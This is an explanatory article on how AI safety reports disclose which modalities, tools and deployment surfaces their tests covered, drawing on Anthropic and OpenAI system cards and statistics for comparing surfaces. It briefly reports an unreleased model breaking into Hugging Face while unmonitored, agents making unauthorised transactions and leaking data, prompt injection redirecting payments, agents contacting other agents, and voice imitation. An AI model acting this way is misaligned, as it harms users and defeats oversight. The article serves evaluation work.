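# Disclosing which modalities, tools and deployment surfaces safety testing covered

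## What safety reports describe and what companies release

Disclosure of test coverage means stating, next to an AI model's safety results, which forms of the model the tests examined. Companies rarely release a model in only one form. The same model may answer typed questions on a website, hold a spoken conversation in a phone app, read photographs, operate a web browser for its user, and work inside other companies' software through an API, the interface outside programs use to send it requests. Each of these forms is a *deployment surface*. Some surfaces differ in *modality*, the kind of input or output (text, image, audio or video). Others handle the same text but differ in what the model can do with it.

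At launch, a company usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it built. Some companies call it a model card or a safety report. The card may cover every deployment surface or only one, and readers often have to work out which.

### The model and the product

Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. The product people use also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's words), tools such as web search, an interface, and *production safeguards*, the filters, monitors and permission checks that a company places around a model in public use. Changing any of these can change the product's behaviour, even if the weights stay the same.

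Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two releases of the same weights. Fable goes to the general public with extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos goes to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successors announced in November. For its tests on harmful requests, the company compared the model through the API with no system prompt to the model on the consumer site claude.ai with a near-final version of that site's system prompt, rather than Fable with Mythos.

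In one of these tests, another Claude model played a user in a long conversation about suicide or self-harm, following a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. The tested model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of the conversations through the API and 94% on claude.ai, a larger gap than the margins of error of 14 and 7 points. In the same kind of test on child safety, the figures were 84% through the API and 100% on claude.ai. Anthropic credits the improvement to the system prompt.

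The 94% figure applies to claude.ai. The 60% figure is more relevant to a developer who builds a counselling app on the API without writing safety instructions, which Anthropic advises API developers to add. The difference between the two settings can also obscure where a problem was fixed. In June 2026, reporting on the previous generation, Anthropic wrote that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with some regressions on suicide and self-harm, and that it was still working on a fix in training. API customers do not automatically get fixes made in the claude.ai system prompt. Even the 94% figure does not quite describe the public product, because Anthropic ran both versions of the test without the real-time checks and monitoring that it adds in production.

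Agents, which take actions as well as answering, show the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities to do damage. The company ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it, while GPT-6 Astra's rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). Readers therefore cannot assume that a policy will have as large an effect on a new model as it had on an old one.

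Tools can also change a score. OpenAI reported better factual-accuracy figures for o3 in its ChatGPT agent card than in o3's own card, because the earlier tests ran without web browsing. A single model name can also cover several models. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, while API customers could call the reasoning model directly. A result for the reasoning model covers only part of what a ChatGPT user would have used.

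Testing a model without its safeguards is still useful, because filters can fail. OpenAI deliberately runs many of its safety tests without system-level safeguards to check that the underlying behaviour is good enough by itself. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, it tested the whole safety system from end to end, which comes closer to what a user meets. Readers can go wrong by mistaking one kind of result for the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone judges a component in isolation and treats the verdict as if it held for the whole system.

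A safety score applies to the full configuration that produced it: the weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and settings. It also applies to a single *snapshot*, a fixed version of a model whose identifier never refers to any other version. A product name, however, can cover several versions. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

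### One request on four surfaces

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant, "My mother is in hospital. Help me get into her bank account so I can pay her rent." He may be a worried son or a thief.

Suppose a user types two sentences into a chat. The system prompt comes before them, and filters can scan the whole message before the model replies and the whole reply before the user sees it. The assistant can only write, so the worst likely outcome is a paragraph on how to get past a bank's security questions. A test set of written requests with graded written answers represents this situation fairly well.

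When a user talks to a model on a phone call, the sound conveys the speaker's age, accent and distress along with the words, and the model may mishear some of them. The voice models described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) listen and speak at the same time, so a filter may not have a finished message to inspect. OpenAI's system instead checks speech during the conversation. It can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. A typed-chat test does not exercise these voice safeguards.

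The voice model may also pass the harder part of his question to a second model, so the substance of the answer comes from different weights. OpenAI ran its voice tests with this delegation switched on, to match its own deployment. But a business can create a new configuration by building a telephone line on the same voice model through the API, where, OpenAI explains, the business may write its own system prompt and delegate to another company's model.

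Instead of giving the man advice, a browser agent can open the bank's website and try to log in. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. The input now includes every page and email the agent reads along the way, most of them written by strangers. One might contain a *prompt injection*, which is a set of instructions hidden in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and may wrongly obey, such as an order to send the rent to a different account. Any harm would come from the bank transfer, so the safeguards that matter here are those that monitor actions, like permission checks and the confirmation policy. A filter that checks only the agent's last message may pass "Done, the rent is paid" even if the money went to the wrong account.

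The last case looks just like the first. The man types the same two sentences into the website of a property-management firm. The firm has fine-tuned a copy of the model, meaning it trained the copy further on its own examples, here thousands of chats in which friendly staff helped tenants to pay quickly. The weights have changed and the firm's system prompt has replaced the original one, so any earlier measurements by the developer were of a different model. It is also unclear who should test the copy. Brundage and colleagues do not count a company as a developer merely for hosting a service where customers do their own fine-tuning, so an audit of developers that uses their definition could miss the copy.

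A *surface-specific test* is a safety test run on the surface it is meant to describe. A *carried-over result* comes from one surface and is used as evidence about another. Carrying results over is often reasonable. If a model can explain in typed chat how banks verify their customers, it can probably do so on the phone too. But typed chat offers no evidence about how the model will act when it catches only part of a spoken name, or when a web page contains an instruction to change the payee. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) use the term external validity for how far results generalise across settings. They call it a major challenge for the whole field because most evaluations take place in controlled and somewhat artificial conditions.

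### What a system card contains and who reads it

The Fable and Mythos card is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: catastrophic risks (such as help with biological weapons), cyberattacks, ordinary harmful requests, agents, alignment (roughly, whether the model deceives people or oversteps its instructions), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. The evidence comes from fixed sets of questions, simulated conversations and *red teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. An outside firm, 10a Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts to try to get usable help with cyberattacks. Anthropic states in each section which configuration it evaluated, and it reports prompt injection results separately for coding, computer use and browser use.

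OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists separate cards for voice, image generation and a cybersecurity model, plus addenda for model updates. In 2024, OpenAI had covered text, vision and audio in a single card for GPT-4o, where it said it had paid extra attention to audio. The company also adds to cards after publication. The first version of the GPT-6 Astra card, published on September 3, 2026, had nothing on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. By the end of that month, OpenAI had added appendices on dots and on two further models.

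Readers of safety reports want different things. Users want to know about the app they use. Developers need to know which safeguards come with the API and which they must supply themselves. Auditors try to verify the company's claims, and researchers compare companies, as the AI Agent Index does for agents. Regulators look for evidence that a company followed its own rules. Anthropic ties its risk assessments to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

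Model cards often leave out details about how testing was done. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or lets outsiders see whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the missing details could be given in one word in a table heading. For example, *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised reporting, says that when a model accepts both images and text, readers need to know whether a result involved both or text alone.

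### What silence about a surface can mean

A system card could lack a result for a phone app's voice mode for at least four reasons.

A company may never have tested voice, and companies sometimes admit to such gaps. OpenAI reports several measurements of how its agents deal with other agents, but says that none of them captures a behavior its staff had noticed in internal testing, in which agents inside Codex, its coding tool, contact other agents working for the same user. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed the tests covered this behavior.

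A company may also have tested voice and left out the results, perhaps because they were bad. The reason can also be routine. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum, and it told readers so. Summaries omit results too. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic presents selected evaluations of Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentions that it conducted others, and refers readers to the system card for its complete "publicly reported" results. That wording is accurate, but it leaves open whether there are unreported results.

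A third possibility is that someone inside the company decided that other results already covered voice. For GPT-Live, OpenAI did not test whether the models could speed up AI research, explaining that the voice models had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence evaluations. For biological and chemical risks, it relied in part on the safeguards of the models that do the delegated work. Readers can dispute both judgements because OpenAI published them, but another company might reason the same way without disclosing it.

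Finally, voice may not have been released yet. Anthropic leaves cells blank for Claude Mythos 5 on claude.ai and notes under each table that the model is not available there. OpenAI likewise wrote that its voice models could not run code at launch, and that it would reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before giving them more tools.

Without such notes, the blanks all look the same. A reader who knows when the voice mode opened to the public can rule out "not yet released", but can rule out little else without test logs and internal memos. The reason for a blank matters because it affects what a developer should do. A developer should run their own tests on a surface that nobody has tested, and should examine the company's argument if it carried over a result from elsewhere. If the company is withholding a bad result, the developer should probably not build on that surface at all, but this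 is also the case the company has the least reason to disclose. A *coverage statement*, the part of a report that lists for each surface what was tested, how and when, is meant to fill in these blanks.

### Why the gaps arise

Most gaps probably have ordinary causes. One is that the field began with text-only models. In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that many existing safety evaluations dealt with such models, and a company with thousands of graded written prompts will naturally reuse them. Sometimes that works. For part of its voice testing, OpenAI converted text prompts into speech. But some risks have no equivalent text prompt to convert. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of showing a model a photograph of a stranger and asking what level of education the person has, which can elicit an answer based on stereotypes.

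Launches also come in stages. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations and promised it within days to ChatGPT subscribers, API customers and users of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A *pre-launch test* is one the company finished before the public could use the surface in question, and a *post-launch test* is one it finished afterwards. In a staged launch, the same test can be pre-launch for one surface and post-launch for another, and a card published on the first day cannot include results from tests still under way for the last surface to open.

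Companies also divide the work between teams. Weidinger and colleagues describe tests of the core model, followed by separate work on each application, where teams add filters, test and fine-tune further, and run checks for particular countries or languages before launching there. A report on the core model can cover everything its own team did and still contain none of this later work.

New tests also take money and time. Anthropic ran its single-message test of harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations, on each of two configurations. A third surface would add another 112, and if that surface were voice, testers would first have to find speakers of Hindi, Korean and Arabic or synthesise their speech. This work falls in the weeks before a launch, when safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, as Brundage and colleagues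 point out.

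## Listing what is released and deciding what needs its own tests

No company can run every safety test on every deployment surface, so it has to rely on results from some surfaces to judge others. To decide which results it can use this way, a safety team first needs a full list of what the company is about to release. The team should build this list from launch plans, API documentation and agreements with outside cloud hosts, because a team that starts from its existing tests will probably list only the surfaces those tests already cover.

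### What to record

Each line of the inventory describes one way of using the model. It should give:

- the inputs the model can read, including web pages and files that strangers wrote
- the outputs it can produce
- the tools it can use, such as web search or control of a browser
- the route of access, meaning the company's own app, its API or an outside host
- the settings that a user or developer can change
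- the production safeguards in force, with a version or a date
- the people who can get access

Settings are easy to overlook because they seem harmless. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 with an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. Fast mode may not affect safety, but a tester who leaves it off is assuming that it doesn't, and should record that assumption. A test can also cover a setting that no customer has. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.1, it had another Claude model probe Mythos in simulated scenarios. In some of them, the investigating model inserted text into Mythos's private reasoning, which commercial users cannot do.

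Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but the model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. An inventory with only one line for Mythos, listing "vetted users" in the access column, would miss this much larger group.

Descriptions of safeguards need a date because companies change safeguards after launch. In a revised card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic updated its description of the safeguards on AI development work, which now included switching the conversation to an Opus model. It also deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier safeguards because the footnote no longer applied.

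### From 108 combinations to ten rows

Larch, an invented assistant, accepts text, images and speech, and replies in text or speech. It can work with no tools, with web search, or with control of a web browser. People reach it through the company's app, the API or an outside cloud host. Its context, the amount of material it can read at once, can be standard or long. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. With 500 test prompts for each, the company would have to grade 54,000 answers for a single kind of risk.

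Many of these combinations do not exist. Suppose the outside host does not offer audio, which removes 24. Browser control works only in the app, which removes another 16. The app does not offer long context, which removes another 18, and speech does not work with long context on the API, which removes another 8. That leaves 42. Someone should try to use the other 66 before ruling them out, since a feature that a company does not advertise may still work. For example, the host might accept an audio file as an ordinary attachment.

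The team can then group the 42 into ten rows:

| Row | Combinations | What the grouping assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. App, typed chat, no tools | 1 | Nothing |
| 2. App, typed chat with web search | 1 | Nothing |
| 3. App, images in and text out, with or without search | 2 | Search does not change what the model will do with a picture |
| 4. App, speech in or out, with or without search | 8 | Dictating a question, hearing an answer read aloud and holding a conversation carry similar risks |
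| 5. App, browser control, typed or image request | 2 | The pages the agent opens matter more than the form of the request |
| 6. App, browser control, speech in or out | 4 | Speech causes the same problems whether the user speaks or only listens |
| 7. API, text or images in and text out, with or without search | 4 | Without the app's system prompt, pictures are no riskier than text |
| 8. API, speech in or out, with or without search | 8 | As in row 4, but under a developer's system prompt |
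| 9. API and outside host, long context | 8 | The host's copy handles long material as the company's own copy does |
| 10. Outside host, standard context | 4 | The host treats text and images alike, with or without search |

Ten rows at 500 prompts each come to 5,000 answers per kind of risk, which is a lot of work but possible. Some of the assumptions are weaker than others. A model that cannot name a stranger in a photograph might find the name once it can search the web, so row 3 needs testing with search on. Row 4 groups eight combinations, but the problem of stopping harmful speech halfway through a sentence doesn't arise when a user dictates a question and reads the reply. Row 9 combines two companies' systems.

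Within a row, the team should test the combination that looks most likely to fail. If it does well, there is some reason to trust the rest, whereas a good result on the easiest combination gives little reason to trust the harder ones.

The hardest combination depends on what the team wants to know. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, testers looking for dangerous capabilities use the most capable settings, the best available software around the model and a version that almost never refuses. They adjust this setup to the access people will have. For example, they fine-tune the model if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. A team that wants to know what ordinary users will encounter should use the default settings and the production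 safeguards.

For each row, the team then either runs a surface-specific test or carries over an existing result and writes beside it why they trust that result.

### When a result can carry over

The simplest reason is that both surfaces run the same weights. This argument holds when the differences between the surfaces don't affect the behaviour being tested. It probably holds for Anthropic's closed-book test of factual accuracy, because the model answers without web search. It fails for the self-harm conversations in the previous section, where the claude.ai system prompt changed the model's behaviour.

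A surface can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. The teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model. If the interface held the teams back, the same weights might be more dangerous behind a better one. A low score for dangerous capability on one surface is therefore less reliable evidence about other surfaces than a high score is.

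A company may also argue that a model is less capable than one it has already assessed. Anthropic made partly this argument when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

This argument holds only if the harm depends on capability, the company measured the right capability, and the older assessment is still sound. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at the capability that matters for the harm. By September, Anthropic rated alignment risk as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anyone who had relied on the comparison with Fable 5 would have had to check whether it still held.

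Companies can badly misjudge what their models can do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

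Judging a model's capability correctly may not be enough to predict how it will behave. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 (programs that check conversations for dangerous content) flag a request, an older and less capable Opus model may take over. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated scenarios with these safeguards on, using Opus 4.8 as the replacement for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and AI research. It found slightly worse behaviour on several measures, because a replacement model could be less aligned than Fable. The "less capable" argument therefore did not hold for how well the model behaved, though it did hold for attacks, where the replacement was less able to give serious help. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo reports that every successful attack in the card's own attack tests ran on the replacement model.

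A company can also point to safeguards that a surface inherits. OpenAI expects to do this often. Under its framework, most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing of safeguards. For example, its GPT-Live voice models depend partly on the safeguards of the models they delegate to. This argument works only if every request on the new surface passes through the safeguard, the safeguard can read the request, and a flag has the same effect as before.

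*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside evaluators tested Fable 5, the effect of a flagged prompt depended on where they ran it. Through the API, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the evaluator had set up a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place, and the only record of the switch was a separate log entry. An evaluator who did not search the logs could have credited Fable with another model's answers. Outside hosts may also add their own filters, so results could differ there too.

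Inherited test results can also be wrong when the safeguard stays the same but the model behind it improves. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. It also adjusted the classifiers to block less harmless work than Fable 5's had at launch. A false-alarm rate measured on Fable 5 would therefore have been wrong for Fable 5.1.

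### Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a useful case because they have the same weights. According to Mowshowitz, they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

A developer can report results under both names when the safeguards don't affect them. Anthropic ran all of its 5.1 tests of honesty and factual accuracy on Mythos. There is little reason to repeat them on Fable, since questions about history or the Denver airport should rarely trigger a bioweapons classifier. The same applies to most results on political bias.

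For dangerous capabilities, test results from Mythos can apply to Fable, but not the reverse. If Mythos cannot do something harmful in biology, Fable should not be able to either, because it has the same weights with more restrictions. But if Fable refuses to help with a cyberattack, the refusal may come from a classifier that Mythos lacks. In Anthropic's audit of the 5.1 pair with safeguards on, Mythos 5.1 helped with forbidden cyberattacks slightly more often than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic attributed to the missing cyber classifiers.

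Test results on harmless requests for one model may not apply to another. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but this result measures only the model's own refusals, not how often Fable 5.1 users are turned away. Anthropic accepts that Fable's classifiers will stop some harmless requests, so a biologist using Fable could still find ordinary work blocked.

Performance on ordinary tasks can differ too. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer, paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, although paddo says the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. Publishing only the Mythos score would have overstated the performance most customers were getting.

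The name "Mythos" also refers to more than one configuration. In its 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the Mythos it evaluated as having no safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring what the weights can do. Customers get a Mythos with some safeguards, and in the audit with safeguards on, Mythos kept every classifier except the cyber ones. An inventory therefore needs at least three entries here, for the model without safeguards, the Mythos that vetted customers use, and Fable. Anthropic says in each section which configuration it tested, which resolves most of the ambiguity, but readers still have to check which Mythos it means.

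### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI has written rules on when an existing assessment stops applying. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model may have reached a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how the company will limit the resulting risks.

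The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only its own staff use them. Another example is a significant change to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the change leaves the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable".

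Suppose Larch had launched as a chat model and gained browser control six months later. OpenAI's tests for biological risk cover whether a system can connect to relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials over the internet. A Capabilities Report on the chat-only Larch could not have covered this, so under rules like OpenAI's, Larch's developer would have good reason to write a new one.

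A company can make a new version of a model by distilling it (training a smaller model on its outputs), fine-tuning it, or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). OpenAI says in a footnote that such versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures, but only if it has already determined that the original model did not cross a High threshold and there is no reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because Critical is above High, OpenAI could not use the footnote to skip cybersecurity safeguards for a distilled copy of Astra.

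The rules also leave most questions about surfaces open. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A voice mode that handled suicidal callers badly would not meet that definition, so the framework would not require a new report on it. OpenAI also does not define "reasonably applicable". Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, decides unclear cases.

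OpenAI promises to publish information about its results for major deployments, including the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. For a model beyond the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

"Major" is also undefined. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would continue to publish findings with each frontier model release. Its earlier examples included the agent products Operator and deep research, so it evidently did not mean only new weights. Still, a new feature on an old model could require an internal report without counting as a major deployment, in which case OpenAI would not have promised to publish anything. The framework also does not require a breakdown by surface,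 so a sentence saying that the company tested "the model" for biological risk might satisfy it.

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, the company said most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold prompted the decision.

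The new version of the Preparedness Framework does not appear to have come out by early December. On September 1, OpenAI was still rating Astra under the existing framework and linking to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's November 18 account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research, internal use and public release, but does not replace the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties in California and the European Union and uses legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI says there that it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework alongside it. For now, the April 2025 rules are the ones to check OpenAI's system cards against.

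It is too early to say whether the rewrite will change what OpenAI tests or publishes for each surface. The measures Constantin describes mostly concern monitoring. OpenAI now samples every token (a small piece of text) that its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using roughly 20% more computing. Since August 7 the monitoring has also covered every use of Astra with tools. An inventory of Astra would therefore need separate lines for use with and without tools, even if the model and the user were the same.

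### Testing a carry-over claim with the same prompts

The most direct way to check a carried-over result is to run the same prompts on both surfaces. The team should fix the snapshot, settings and grading rules beforehand, and graders should not know which surface an answer came from. The team also has to decide how to count refusals and switches to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how some evaluators of Fable 5 tried to measure its own abilities without Opus's help, while others scored what a user would get, including refusals and switches to Opus. Either choice can be right, but the team has to make the same one for both surfaces.

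Suppose Larch's team sends 500 harmful requests through typed chat and the same 500 through voice. Chat fails on 10 of them (2%) and voice on 20 (4%). Voice looks twice as bad, but some of the gap could be luck. The standard error measures how much a difference like this tends to vary by chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, it is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0108,

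or about 1.1 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally ask for. With 1,200 prompts on each surface and the same failure rates, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the gap is about 2.9 standard errors, which would be hard to put down to luck.

But these are not really independent samples, because both surfaces received the same prompts. The team can therefore compare each prompt's two results. Say 8 prompts failed on both surfaces, 2 failed only in chat, 12 failed only in voice, and the other 478 passed on both. Only the 14 prompts with different results help to show which surface is worse. If the surface made no difference, those 14 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 6% for a gap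 as large as the one in the unpaired comparison. So 500 prompts may be enough after all.

Pairing helps this much only when the same prompts tend to fail on both surfaces. If no prompt had failed on both, the split would have been 20 to 10, and the evidence would have been about as weak as before. Whatever the overlap, pairing also lets the team listen to the conversations that went wrong only in voice (12 here) and try to find out why.

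Models also give different answers when the same prompt is repeated. Running each prompt a few times on the same surface will show how many results change by chance alone. Repeats do not replace new prompts, though, because 500 different prompts cover far more cases than 100 prompts run five times each.

A claim that test results carry over from one surface to another usually needs evidence that the two are alike, which is harder to get than evidence that they differ. If chat and voice both failed on 2% of 500 prompts, the true gap could still be about 1.7 points in either direction. The team should decide in advance how large a gap it would accept. To rule out a gap of 1 point, it would need about 1,500 prompts on each surface, even if the two measured rates were identical (again treating the samples as independent). With any number of prompts, the comparison covers only risks that the team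 can test on both surfaces, so it leaves out misheard names, which occur only in voice.

A perfect score needs the same caution. If the true failure rate were 1%, a run of 300 prompts would still produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even after a perfect score on 300 prompts, the true rate could be close to 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures a week at a million such requests a week.

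## Testing and reporting voice and image modes

Testing voice mode with the same prompts used for chat misses problems that typed prompts can't reproduce, such as a model talking over a crying caller. An attached photograph can also make a harmless question dangerous, so testing these modes properly takes real sound and real pictures. Readers also need to know what the model received, such as a recording or a transcript, and what the graders examined.

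### Synthetic speech, recordings and live calls

The easiest way to test a voice mode is to have a text-to-speech program read written prompts aloud. Testers can reuse their old prompts and grading rules, repeat the test exactly, and play the same sentence in many voices. But the program doesn't mumble, cough or restart a sentence halfway through unless someone tells it to, and written prompts are unlikely to include requests phrased the way people speak, such as "It's my mum's, um, the bank thing, can you get me in."

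Recordings of real users include accents, traffic noise and half-finished sentences. But testers need permission to use them, and people who call about suicide or a crime may be the least willing to give it. If the new model answers differently from the original one, the user's next recorded sentence may also make no sense, so recordings work best for judging one reply at a time.

In a live call, a person talks to the model through the actual product. Live calls are the best way to test interruptions, long silences and safeguards that activate while the model is speaking. They are also slow and expensive, and because no two are alike, it is hard to compare versions of a model. A second AI model can play the caller, as one plays the user in Anthropic's typed conversations about self-harm, but then the caller's speech is synthetic again.

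Testers also have to choose between grading a transcript and grading the audio. Transcripts are convenient because existing text filters and graders work on them. But "I'm so proud of you" reads the same whether the voice was tender or sarcastic, and a transcript leaves out shouting, moaning, sound effects and imitation of the caller's own voice. If a company makes claims about any of these, a person or a program has to evaluate the audio itself.

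### The GPT-4o tests of 2024

GPT-4o could take in text, audio, images and video, and produce text, audio and images, all with one neural network. In its August 2024 system card for the model, OpenAI concentrated on speech. More than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June, in four phases:

| Phase | Red teamers | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
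|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and longer |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Longer, in real time |

The red teamers used an internal tool for the first three phases. In the fourth, they used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's voice feature at the time, in the iPhone app. The table lists video only in phase 4 and image output only in phase 3. In a companion document, OpenAI excluded "image capabilities" from the card's scope. OpenAI presumably meant image generation, since the same document promises a discussion of vision. The card also disclosed that when OpenAI published it, external red teaming of the API was still under way.

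For scored tests, OpenAI used its speech program, Voice Engine, to read existing text prompts aloud, and graded only the words of the replies except where the sound itself mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that equations and code are awkward to read aloud, so an apparent failure of the model might be a failure of the speech program. It also acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent real users' intonation, background noise or cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time), and that a transcript of the reply would miss odd noises or a change of voice.

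On these converted prompts, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred strongly from text to speech. That seems fair for clean speech, since the rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 7% could easily be chance if each mode was tested on only 500 prompts. But in the same card, OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that safety weakened with poor sound quality, background noise and echoes, and when someone interrupted the model. The 93% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a call from a busy street.

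To test accents, the company compared its three official voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. The model's abilities were slightly but not significantly worse with the more varied voices, and its safety behaviour didn't seem to change. Voice Engine generated the speech for this test too, so the test varied the voice but left out the grammar, vocabulary and hesitations of real speakers from those countries.

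The card is most informative on risks that have no equivalent in text, such as identifying a person by voice. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to do this 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. Another such risk is guessing a speaker's traits. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence and to hedge when asked about an accent, and the share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%.

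Testers also found rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally began to speak in the user's voice, a problem that grading transcripts alone would not have revealed. The company built a classifier that checks the audio as the model talks and ends the conversation if the voice departs from the approved one. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, although it may have cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

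The card's main limit, stated in a footnote, is that most of OpenAI's tests for severe risks under the Preparedness Framework, and the assessments by outside groups, focused on text and vision. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model after OpenAI had released a version that produced only text. The low risk ratings for cyberattacks and biological threats were therefore carried over to voice. This inference is reasonable because hacking instructions are no more useful spoken than written, and probably less.

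A warm voice might change minds where an article would not. The company did test GPT-4o's speech for persuasion, and rated voice as low risk and text as just into medium. But the two studies measured different things. The text study measured opinions on selected political topics and compared the model's writing with that of professionals. In the voice study, more than 3,800 people gave hypothetical party preferences after hearing an audio clip or holding a conversation. The model's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. These results suggest that GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a human voice, but they don't show that it was less persuasive than GPT-4o's text.

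The company ran 22 tests of medical knowledge, all in text. In this case, it wrote that future work would have to establish whether the results carried over beyond text, as it had seen with refusals.

### GPT-Live in 2026

Two years later, OpenAI tested its GPT-Live voice models on two new sets of prompts. The company took one set from recordings by ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. It created the other by generating difficult requests from its safety policies and converting them into speech. The scores below are for GPT-Live-1, which is the larger GPT-Live model, and for the model it replaced, which powered Advanced Voice Mode. A score of 1.00 is perfect.

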